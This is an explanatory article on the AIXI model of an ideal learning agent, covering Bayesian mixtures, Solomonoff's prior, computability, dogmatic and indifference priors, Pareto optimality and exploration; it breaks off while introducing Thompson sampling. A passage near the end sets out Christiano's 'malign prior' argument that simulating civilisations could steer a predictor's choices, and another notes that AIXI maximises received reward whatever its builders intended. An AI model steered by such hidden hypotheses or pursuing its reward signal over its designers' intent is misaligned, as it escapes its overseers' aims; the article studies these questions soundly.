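# AIXI, reflective oracles and the grain of truth: results and open problems

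## What is AIXI, and what does it assume?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent begins with a set of hypotheses about the world, roughly every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives the simpler ones more weight. It revises the weights as evidence comes in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it to study perfect learning and planning without limits on computing power. An unlucky choice of the initial weights (the prior) can make the agent behave very badly. For a long time, nobody could describe two such agents that held consistent beliefs about each other, because neither appeared among the other's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent learns to predict another agent if its prior gives the other's actual behaviour some positive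 probability, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Reflective oracles, a theoretical device from 2015, made it possible to meet this condition for a wide class of agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) presents a general version of the solution. Much less is known about agents that have to run on real computers, or that are themselves part of the world they model.

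### The agent, the environment and the value of a policy

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), supervised by Hutter, describes an agent that interacts with an environment in time steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far.

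A policy is a rule giving the probability of each next action after any history (game theorists call this a strategy). An environment is a rule giving the probability of each next percept after any history and action. In AIXI's setting, the next percept may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago, whereas most theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. The environment may also contain traps, mistakes after which no later action can recover the lost reward.

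Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because an infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value, the theory gives the reward at step $k$ a discount weight $\gamma_k$ and requires the weights to have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is then the expected discounted reward still to come:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h\right]$$

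Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 (no reward ever again) and 1 (full reward at every step). The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so the agent plans about that far ahead.

If the agent knew the environment, finding the best policy would be pure planning. It would take the maximum over its own next action, average over the percepts that might follow, take the maximum over the action after that, and so on down the tree:

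$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots$$

With finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and summable discount weights, an optimal policy always exists. The problem is hard even with unlimited computing power because the agent does not know which environment it is in.

### The mixture over environments

AIXI deals with its ignorance in the Bayesian way. Take a list of candidate environments and give each candidate $\nu$ a positive weight $w(\nu)$. The weighted average

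$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu$$

is a Bayesian mixture, and it behaves like one more environment, so the agent can plan in it exactly as above. After history $h$ the weight of each candidate becomes

$$w(\nu\mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gave to the percepts in $h$, given the actions. A candidate that gave the observed percepts a higher probability than the average candidate gains weight. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the candidates under these updated weights, so the agent never has to commit itself to a single best guess about the world.

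A Bayesian agent of this sort can use any list of environments and any weights. AIXI's list contains all "lower semicomputable" environments, a class explained below that includes every environment a program can simulate. AIXI weights each environment $\nu$ in proportion to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$ on a fixed universal Turing machine (UTM), a machine that can run any program. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a slight variant, in which an environment's weight is the sum of the weights of all machines that generate it.

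An equivalent definition of $\xi$ needs no list. Suppose a program for the UTM is written by flipping a coin for each bit, so that a program $p$ of length $|p|$ turns up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. Then $\xi$ gives a sequence of percepts the probability that such a random program, when it receives the agent's actions as input, prints those percepts. Without the actions, $\xi$ becomes Solomonoff's prior $M$, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a universal method for predicting sequences of symbols. The prior follows Ockham's razor, since short programs count for more. It also follows Epicurus's older maxim that one should keep every explanation that fits the evidence, since every program that prints the right sequence counts for something.

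No policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all these environments with these weights. Shane Legg and Hutter turned that average into a formal measure of intelligence, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI is the measure's upper bound by definition. The weights depend on the UTM, so the ranking does too.

### A small example

In a toy example with two possible environments, an agent has two levers, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B. The right lever does so with probability 0.5 in both. Suppose the shortest program for A is 3 bits long and the shortest for B is 5 bits. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters here.) The weights $2^{-3}$ and $2^{-5}$ have a ratio of 4 to 1, so the agent initially assigns probability 0.8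 to A and 0.2 to B.

The expected reward from the left lever is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, against 0.5 from the right. The agent pulls left and gets nothing. That outcome had probability 0.1 in environment A and 0.9 in B, so the new weights are in the ratio $0.8\times0.1$ to $0.2\times0.9$, or 0.08 to 0.18. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are about 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. The expected reward from the left lever on the next pull is now about 0.35, which is lower than the 0.5 from the right.

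Whether the agent switches depends on how many pulls remain. If one or two remain, it switches to the right lever. If three remain, and all count equally, it tries the left lever once more. Pulling right three times has an expected total of 1.50, while trying left again has about 1.53, because a success would raise its belief in A back to 0.8 and make the left lever worth pulling for the rest of the game. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore because the planning formula already accounts for what it would learn.

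It counts only to a limited extent, though. An agent that always looks just one pull ahead pulls right after the first failure. Since the right lever pays equally often in A and B, nothing the agent sees from then on can change the weights. If the true environment is A, it loses 0.4 reward per pull forever.

### Programs that fall silent, and dominance

$\xi$ and $M$ are semimeasures, which means that the probabilities of a string's possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. The shortfall arises because some programs print a few symbols and then halt, or compute forever without printing another. It causes trouble throughout this literature. Suppose that, of all the random programs for some small machine, half print an endless run of 0s, a quarter print an endless run of 1s, and a quarter print a single 0 and then nothing more. The probability that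 the output starts with 0 is 3/4, the probability that it starts with 00 is 1/2, and the probability that it starts with 01 is zero. The two continuations of 0 add up to only 1/2, and the missing 1/4 is the probability that no second symbol is printed.

Excluding the programs that fall silent would remove the missing probability, but no algorithm can identify them all. Leike examined the mixture over only the programs that print for ever and found that it is harder to compute than $M$. Solomonoff instead rescaled the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. AIXI's usual definition leaves them unscaled. Rewards are never negative and the missing probability adds nothing to their expected sum, so an environment that falls silent is treated as if it gave reward 0 from then on. This convention affects what the agent chooses. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*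 (2025) studies how to assign values under a semimeasure in general. For rewards that are non-negative and can be 0, it finds that the usual value function agrees with a Choquet integral, which is well defined even when probabilities do not add up to 1.

These mixtures are good learners because of a property called dominance. One distribution $Q$ dominates another, $P$, if there is a constant $c>0$ such that $Q(x)\ge c\,P(x)$ for every finite sequence $x$. A Bayesian mixture dominates every member of its list because the sum that defines it contains the term $w(\nu)\,\nu$ and no term is negative. Likewise, $M$ dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

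A short argument in Leike's thesis shows why this matters. Suppose some program of $n$ bits prints the true sequence, and a predictor always guesses the symbol that $M$ rates as more probable. Whenever the guess is wrong, $M$ must have given the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability that $M$ assigns to the sequence so far falls by at least half. But that probability can never fall below $2^{-n}$, the program's own contribution, so the predictor can make at most $n$ wrong guesses, however long the sequence continues.

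For an agent that acts, dominance gives a weaker guarantee. Leike proves that if the true environment is on the list, the agent's estimate of the value of any policy converges to the true value as long as the agent follows that policy. The theorem does not cover policies that the agent does not follow. The short-sighted lever-puller, for example, is exactly right about the lever it pulls but never corrects its mistake about the other one.

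### A ladder of computability

AIXI is incomputable, but that description is imprecise because some incomputable quantities are much easier to approximate than others. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels, each including the one before it.

| Level | What a program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | the exact value, after which it stops | the probability $2^{-n}$ of one particular run of $n$ fair coin flips |
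| Estimable | the value to within any error named in advance | a probability of $1/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Lower semicomputable | estimates that only rise and converge to the value, with no sign of how far they still have to go | the probability that a random program ever halts |
| Limit-computable | estimates that converge to the value but may move up and down on the way, with no known bound on the error at any stage | the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives to the next symbol, once it has seen the earlier ones |

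We can approximate the third example by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ halts. The total rises towards the true value, but we can never tell whether another short program will halt. We can approximate $M(x)$, the probability that a random program prints something beginning with $x$, in the same way.

$M$ cannot be estimable. If it were, a program could compute at each step which symbol $M$ assigns less probability and print that one, so $M$ would mispredict every symbol. But the program has finite length, so by dominance $M$ can mispredict its output only finitely often.

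Using $M$ for prediction moves it up another level. The probability of the next symbol is the ratio $M(xa)/M(x)$, and because the approximations to both numbers increase at unknown speeds, their ratio can rise or fall. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that updating AIXI's own mixture on evidence often has the same effect. AIXI's choice of action adds the problem of telling whether two actions have exactly equal value, and its level needs separate discussion.

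Many authors, including Leike, use "computable" for what Wyeth and colleagues call "estimable", so a "computable environment" usually means one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired precision.

### What changing the machine does to prediction

Everything in the definition of $M$ is fixed except the UTM. Program lengths depend on it in the way that the length of a piece of software depends on the programming language, and someone could design a machine on which an absurd hypothesis has a one-bit program. For prediction this turns out to be tolerable. If $U$ and $U'$ are two UTMs, some program of a fixed length $c$ makes $U'$ imitate $U$. Put that translator in front of any program for $U$ and it runs on $U'$, so for every $x$

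$$K_{U'}(x) \le K_{U}(x) + c$$

This is the invariance theorem. Together with the halving argument, it limits the number of errors that an odd choice of machine can cause. If a sequence has a 500-bit program on $U$ and the translator takes 1,000 bits, a predictor that uses $U'$ makes at most 1,500 errors.

A similar bound covers random sources, where even a perfect predictor, one that knows the true probabilities, makes mistakes. For a source of complexity 100 bits, when the perfect predictor's expected errors reach 10,000, the bound allows Solomonoff's predictor about 2,500 more. At a million expected errors it allows about 24,000 more, so the allowed excess falls from 25 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Using a different UTM changes the complexity by a constant, and the percentage still shrinks as errors accumulate. The constant can be enormous, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular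 stretch of time that holds for all machines.

Leike argues that AIXI can have no theorem of this kind, using an example from Hutter. In one environment, action $\alpha$ leads to reward 0 forever and action $\beta$ to reward 1 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent has to act before it has any evidence, so its choice depends on its prior. If the UTM gives the wrong environment the shorter program, the agent gets reward 0 forever, and its loss grows by 1 with every step. A predictor that guesses wrong can correct itself after seeing the next symbol, but this agent can't recover, even though it learns of its mistake at once.

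### The assumptions

AIXI's guarantees depend on the true environment being on its list. Leike regards this as a weak assumption because the list is so large. Current physical theories are computable, and a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. But AIXI itself is incomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is in general not on the first one's list. This exclusion gives rise to the grain of truth problem.

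The agent also needs unlimited computation, for two reasons. Its beliefs are a sum over infinitely many programs, many of which never finish. Its planning formula also covers every possible future, and even in a known environment, ten possible actions and ten possible percepts per step give $10^{40}$ futures over twenty steps. *From AGI to ASI* treats the incomputability of AIXI and of the intelligence measure as the main obstacle to using either.

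AIXI also assumes that the environment affects the agent only through percepts, and that the agent affects the environment only through actions. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It fails for a robot, whose processor is part of the world, draws power from it and can break. An agent that is part of its own world is called an embedded agent, and the theory of such agents is much less developed.

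Finally, AIXI receives a reward with each percept. Leike says explicitly that the theory does not cover where the reward comes from. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, and the equations have no term for whether that reward still matches what the people who built the reward channel intended.

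## Can a badly chosen prior make AIXI behave badly?

When the environment offers no second chance, one wrong guess can lose AIXI all future reward, as in Hutter's example of two actions that lead to permanent reward 0 or 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the prior can also ruin the agent in ordinary tasks where a better action stays available at every step, such as choosing among slot machines or predicting the next bit of a sequence. For some choices of UTM, AIXI repeats a poor action forever in such tasks.

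### The indifference prior

The milder of the two constructions gives AIXI no reason to prefer one action to another. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, meaning that the discount weights are zero after some step $m$. For every such $m$, there is a universal mixture (a Bayesian mixture that gives every lower semicomputable environment positive weight) under which all policies have the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal.

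Leike and Hutter build this mixture by altering the UTM. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The altered machine $U'$ reads the first $m$ bits of its program as a key and runs the remaining bits as an ordinary program on the original machine $U$. At step $k$, $U'$ flips the agent's action if the $k$th bit of the key is 1, and otherwise passes it to that program unchanged.

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:t}) = U(p,\;a_{1:t}\ \mathrm{xor}\ s_{1:t})$$

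Here $s$ is the key and $p$ is the ordinary program. $U'$ is still universal because a key of $m$ zeros makes it behave exactly like $U$.

In the coin-flipping definition of the mixture, every key has the same weight. Suppose the agent lives for three steps. At each step, the simulated environment receives a 0 or a 1 with probability one half each, whatever the agent does. The percepts may reveal that the key flipped the first action, but each step has its own key bit, so that knowledge doesn't help later. Any sequence of percepts therefore has the same probability under every sequence of actions, so all actions tie at each step and AIXI's behaviour depends only on its rule for breaking ties. If the rule is to take the first action on a list, AIXI takes that action at every step.

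This prior is artificial because $U'$ has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and its design depends on the lifetime. The theorem no longer applies if the agent lives longer on the same machine, and it does not cover geometric discounting, whose weights never reach zero. Leike and Hutter also point out that prediction has a comparable weakness. The number of errors Solomonoff's predictor makes is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. If that program is longer than $m$ bits, this bound does not limit the errors in the first $m$ predictions. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, translating a program from $U$ to $U'$ adds 1,000 bits to its length, so a predictor could also make errors for all 1,000 steps.

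### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior is more troubling because it needs no finite lifetime and only a small change to the machine. For any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$, and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one after every history in which the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$.

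The construction starts from an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes. At the first departure, $\nu$ gives reward 0, and it gives reward 0 at every later step whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter call this state hell. Because $\pi$ is computable and $\xi$ is lower semicomputable, $\nu$ is lower semicomputable too, which puts it on AIXI's list. They then blend the two:

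$$\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\nu$$

A short lemma in the paper shows that blending a universal mixture with any lower semicomputable environment yields another universal mixture, as long as the original keeps a positive share. The share can be as small as one likes, since universality requires only that every environment has some weight. (The 2015 paper uses the shares $\varepsilon/2$ and $1/2$. The shares above come from Leike's thesis, which also builds a separate punishing twin for each environment, so that the proof covers lists that do not include the mixture itself.)

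While the agent follows $\pi$, the ordinary and punishing components give every percept the same probability, so their weights stay at $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ respectively. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 1 under the ordinary component and exactly 0 under the punishing one, so its value under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$ by assumption, so AIXI follows $\pi$, and the same argument applies at the next step.

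Suppose that policy P presses the left of two buttons at every step and earns 0.1 each time. In the true environment, the right button would pay 1 every time. The agent's beliefs consist of an ordinary hypothesis with weight 0.05 and a punishing hypothesis with weight 0.95, and the two agree about everything that happens while the agent keeps pressing left. The most that pressing right can be worth is

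$$0.05\times 1 + 0.95\times 0 = 0.05$$

and pressing left is worth 0.1. The agent presses left and receives 0.1. Both hypotheses gave that outcome the same probability, say $x$, so the updated weight of the punishing hypothesis is

$$\frac{0.95\,x}{0.95\,x+0.05\,x} = 0.95$$

After a million steps the weight is still 0.95, and the agent has collected 100,000 units of reward out of a possible million. A single press of the right button would have tested the punishing hypothesis decisively, since that hypothesis gives probability zero to any reward other than 0, but the agent is never willing to press it.

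AIXI may abandon P if it comes to expect too little reward from P. If it expects only 0.03 per step from the left button, pressing right is better when the ordinary hypothesis predicts an average reward above 0.6 per step for doing so, since $0.05\times0.6=0.03$. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows P at much lower rewards, and at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ it does so even if P earns only a hundred-thousandth of the maximum.

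Leike and Hutter prove that, for any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal mixture for which AIXI's value is within that margin of the policy's in every environment. They choose a number of steps $k$ so large that the rewards after step $k$ hardly count, then choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that AIXI imitates the policy for those $k$ steps. With geometric discounting at 0.99, imitating the policy for 459 steps brings the two values within 0.01 of each other. If the lifetime is finite, AIXI can imitate the policy throughout, so every policy is AIXI's policy for some universal mixture.

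In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. A prior that is dogmatic about this policy makes AIXI do worse than random guessing, which earns an average of 1/2. In a slot machine task, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep playing any machine whose average reward is above zero.

Some agents are immune to this problem. An agent that cares only about the next reward still learns to predict sequences, because it loses nothing by disobeying the dogmatic policy when it expects that policy to guess wrongly. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally if they look further and further ahead as time passes and their list contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, environments in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other. No such environment contains a permanent hell, so no weighting of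 the list can make the agent expect one.

### Why the invariance theorem does not help

The invariance theorem limits how much a change of machine can lengthen programs. According to Leike and Hutter, running the original machine on the dogmatic one takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is 5 bits for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 20 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, using the dogmatic machine raises the bound on a predictor's total errors by 5, but the agent with the two buttons loses 0.9 at every step forever.

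A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it believes, so the data correct its weights, but what an agent observes depends on its actions. An agent that believes the right button leads to hell never presses it, so it never learns that the belief is false. Hutter proved in 2005 that AIXI's predictions about the results of following its own policy still become accurate, and the agent in the example is right that pressing left gives a reward of 0.1.

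Recent work on prediction confirms the contrast. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the invariance result as a pair of inequalities: for any two UTMs $U$ and $V$ there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that

$$c\,M_U(x)\le M_V(x)\le C\,M_U(x)$$

for every string $x$, and for this reason algorithmic information theory treats the choice of machine as largely insignificant. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) takes the same view of induction, provided that the reference machine has short interpreters for the other machines people might care about. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends the idea to predictors that learn from samples of a universal mixture. If training uses one UTM and testing another, the average-case guarantee keeps its form, with extra terms that depend on the translation cost $c$ between the machines and on $4^c$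 times the training error. Those terms do not grow with the length of the sequence. As Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes, the usual answer to the charge that the prior is arbitrary is that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate.

None of this carries over to the agent. The ordinary and dogmatic mixtures also stay within constant factors of each other, since $\xi'$ is never less than $0.05\,\xi$. But a 20-fold change in the weight of an untested hypothesis is enough to reverse the agent's choice between two buttons, and the agent then doesn't collect the data that would offset the change.

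### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Before 2015, several theorems seemed to show that AIXI was the best possible agent whatever the UTM. One was Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment on a given list and strictly better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the list contains all computable environments.

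The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a clever policy beats a foolish one in at least one environment and never does worse. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Take the earliest such history that matters for the advantage, and say that the foolish policy presses left there while the clever one presses right. Now define an environment that replays the percepts of that history step by step, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent presses left and reward 0 forever if it presses anything else. The foolish policy does strictly better in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that the clever policy never does worse.

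Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". It is always on the list, even if the foolish policy is incomputable, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. The environment also needs only finitely many internal states, so the problem remains even if the list is restricted to finite-state environments. Leike's thesis extends the proof to randomised policies by rewarding an action that the foolish policy is more likely to take than the clever policy is.

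An agent that always presses left is thus Pareto optimal, and so is one that minimises its reward. The theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains true, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies. Comparing policies environment by environment cannot rank them, because every policy is rewarded in some environment in the class.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence depends on the machine

To rank policies one has to weight the environments, and the intelligence measure of Legg and Hutter does so. The score of a policy $\pi$ is its value from the start of the interaction, averaged over environments with the weights of the universal prior:

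$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu(\epsilon)=V^\pi_\xi(\epsilon)$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for the empty history. Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the list includes one environment that always pays 0 and one that always pays 1, and no policy can do anything about either. AIXI has the highest score if it uses the same $\xi$ as the measure. (An older notion, balanced Pareto optimality, which compares policies by their weighted average over environments, turns out to be the same thing as having the highest score.)

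If the two mixtures differ, AIXI's score can be almost anything. Leike and Hutter note that a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score by storing what a perfect reward-minimiser would do in the first $k$ steps, with $k$ large enough that later rewards hardly count. They then give AIXI a prior that is dogmatic about this policy. The resulting agent maximises expected reward under its own universal mixture but scores within any chosen margin of the worst possible policy under the other mixture.

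One can also fix the agent and choose a measure that gives it a low score. Let $a_1$ be the first action of some AIXI. Define an environment in which $a_1$ leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever, and give this environment 99 per cent of the weight in the measure. This AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. One can likewise choose a measure that puts any given computable policy very close to the maximum score, even one that does nothing.

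Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since no optimality result for it is both non-trivial and independent of the UTM. Later work mostly states AIXI's optimality relative to the prior, though *From AGI to ASI* adds that this prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. Those principles support giving weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ to an environment of complexity $K(\nu)$, but they do not determine which UTM is used to measure complexity, and the dogmatic prior results entirely from that choice.

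*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a separate criticism, of the simplicity weighting itself. It welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them as Legg and Hutter do. On that view, the measure would lack a good justification even if people agreed on a reference machine.

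### Priors chosen in good faith

Leike and Hutter constructed both priors to make AIXI fail, and they describe the machines behind them as unnatural. Their theorems do not show whether a machine chosen for ordinary reasons would cause similar failures.

Commenters on the online forum LessWrong debated this soon after a post there explained the result. One suggested picking an existing programming language such as C++ without adding anything strange. Several shared the intuition that the trouble arises only with a language designed to cause it. Others agreed with the intuition but replied that it was not a proof.

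A rough count of bits supports the intuition. The punishing twin of an environment needs a longer program than the environment itself, since the program must also contain the policy and the rule for punishing departures from it. If this adds 20 bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight, and following the policy never raises that ratio. Another twin, which gives reward 1 forever after any departure, would take about as many bits and would encourage the agent to depart from the policy. But the figure of 20 bits depends on the machine. A language with a built-in instruction for "punish any departure from the default" could reduce it to one or two, and a prior over large programs might unintentionally include many punishing environments.

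One commenter thought the problem was worse than the others supposed, because for any choice of language there is a computable environment that ruins AIXI, so an adversary who knows the agent can always defeat it. The same is true of any fixed rule of action, since an environment can always punish whatever the rule prescribes first, so this gives no reason to prefer some other agent to AIXI. Another commenter suggested ignoring hypotheses with tiny probabilities, a standard defence against gambles in which a minute chance of an enormous payoff dominates the decision. This fails because the dogmatic prior gives hell a high probability, so the defence would discard the ordinary hypothesis instead.

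Some commenters argued that the agent does nothing wrong, since obeying is sensible if you believe you are probably in a world that punishes disobedience forever. The post's author agreed that the agent should follow its prior, but blamed the choice of a language that made such a world artificially likely. Another commenter concluded that choosing a complexity-based prior settles which prior to use for a passive predictor, but not for an agent that acts.

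Cole Wyeth, who wrote the paper on limit-computable grains of truth with Hutter and others, defends AIXI in a January 2025 LessWrong post, *responses to all criticisms of aixi*. He argues that no prior represents pure ignorance, and that the choice of UTM encodes some knowledge because what counts as simple depends on the language used. He also argues that an agent behaves reasonably when it refuses to explore because it judges exploration too dangerous, and that people can still correct its beliefs by giving it suitable experience. This is a persuasive defence of the agent's reasoning, but in making it he concedes much of Leike and Hutter's point. If the choice of UTM encodes knowledge, it can also encode false beliefs, so how well AIXI performs depends on someone having chosen the UTM well.

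A less lopsided prior than the one in the example can also do this damage. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.2 to the hypothesis that departing leads to hell, and 0.8 to hypotheses under which departing would earn 0.6 on average. Departing is then worth 0.48, so an agent that already earns 0.5 stays where it is. If departing would in fact earn 1, the agent forgoes half the available reward forever. Someone choosing a prior in good faith could easily give the hell hypothesis a probability of 0.2. The agent's caution may even be wise, because some environments do contain traps, and the rewards it has seen cannot show whether this is one of them.

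Laurent Orseau had already proved that, whatever the prior, no Bayesian agent of this type is asymptotically optimal if the list contains all computable environments. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent's value converges to that of an agent who knows the environment. For each such Bayesian agent there is some environment in which, from some step onwards, its value stays exactly 1/2 below the best possible. Leike's thesis restates the result. Orseau attributes it to the "good enough effect": the agent eventually decides that more exploration is not worthwhile, and so misses later changes in the environment that only exploration would reveal. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, theorists had conjectured that AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Orseau's result refutes this even for the most sensible UTM. However, this failure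 is confined to certain environments, whereas a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a bad policy in almost any environment where that policy yields some reward.

Averaging over machines does not remove the choice either, because someone still has to decide how much weight each machine receives. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) places a prior over UTMs and predicts with the resulting mixture. As long as that higher-level prior includes all UTMs, the method yields exactly the same class of priors over sequences as ordinary Solomonoff induction. A bad choice of weights therefore amounts to a bad choice of machine.

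A universal prior could also contain hostile hypotheses that nobody intended. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a short program may describe an entire universe, in which a civilisation may evolve and run many simulations of predictors like ours. If that civilisation altered its simulations just after important decisions, a predictor that took this possibility seriously would expect strange consequences from some of its actions. The hypothesis "I am in one of these simulations" need not be much more complex than "I am in the real world". Wei Dai compared the lengths of the two programs, each of which must specify laws of physics, starting conditions and the observer's place in the universe. If the lengths are similar, the prior gives the two hypotheses similar weights. An agent that expected simulators to punish certain actions would then behave much as if it had a dogmatic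 prior.

Wyeth first dismissed the argument, then partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's prior does not assume that the predictor is a computer inside the world, so a hypothesis about the real world needs extra bits to locate a sensor attached to a robot or a brain rather than one inside a star. If the simulators care only about decision-makers, the simulation hypothesis gets much of that information without extra bits. Wyeth still lists many conditions that the simulating universe would have to meet. It must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have vast computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing universes they cannot reach. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the simulation hypothesis, although its influence may take many years to fade. Wyeth guesses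 that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". Others on LessWrong have argued both sides. The site's index of the debate, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists one essay titled *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* and another that accepts the claim but says it is not a big deal.

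## Can exploration or training undo a bad prior?

An agent can often correct a false belief by testing it, so the obvious repair for a bad prior is more exploration. AIXI already explores when it calculates that exploring is worthwhile, but it bases that calculation on the same prior. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that this can leave the agent short of the best possible reward, whatever fixed prior it starts with.

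### Why AIXI stops exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small case. One lever always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else never pays at all. The agent gives probability 1/2 to "never", spreads the other half over the possible starting steps with earlier ones more likely, and discounts by 0.9 per step. At the start, the chance that the second lever already pays is 1/4, so trying it once is worth

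$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5\approx 0.59$$

against 0.5 for the safe lever, and the agent tries it. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing. The probability of "never" is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent goes back to the safe lever for good. If the other lever starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent never finds out and loses half the available reward forever. Nobody designed this prior to mislead.

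Orseau's general proof, which Leike restates in his thesis, uses an environment where exploring forfeits a growing share of future reward. The safe action gives reward 1/2. Exploring at step $t$ brings a run of zero rewards so long that it covers all but a fraction $1/t$ of the discounted future. If AIXI explored infinitely often there, its policy would be worth at most $1/t$ each time it set out to explore. A Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so AIXI's estimate would have to sink towards 0 at those moments. But this environment is on AIXI's list with some weight, say 0.01, and that weight never falls below its starting value, because the environment is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to every percept AIXI receives. AIXI's estimate of the value it can achieve is therefore always at least $0.01\times0.5=0.005$, which is a contradiction.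 So AIXI explores only finitely many times. A second environment is identical until AIXI has stopped exploring, and from then on its exploring action always gives reward 1. AIXI gets 1/2 per step there, while an informed agent gets 1.

### What asymptotic optimality requires

Since chance affects what an agent sees, the gap between its value and the best possible value can shrink to zero in several senses. A policy is asymptotically optimal "in mean" if the expected gap does so in every environment $\mu$ on the list:

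$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\right]\to 0$$

as the history $h$ gets longer. Here $V^*_\mu$ is the value of the best policy in $\mu$. An agent that meets this condition can go on making bad mistakes forever, as long as the probability of making one at any given step falls towards zero. Strong asymptotic optimality rules this out by requiring the gap itself to vanish with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap vanish when averaged over time.

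Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. An agent has to keep exploring forever, in long stretches, because the environment may change just after it stops.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a way of choosing between uncertain options that supplies this exploration. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to AIXI's setting. The agent repeats three steps:

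1. Draw one environment at random from the list, each with a probability equal to its current weight.
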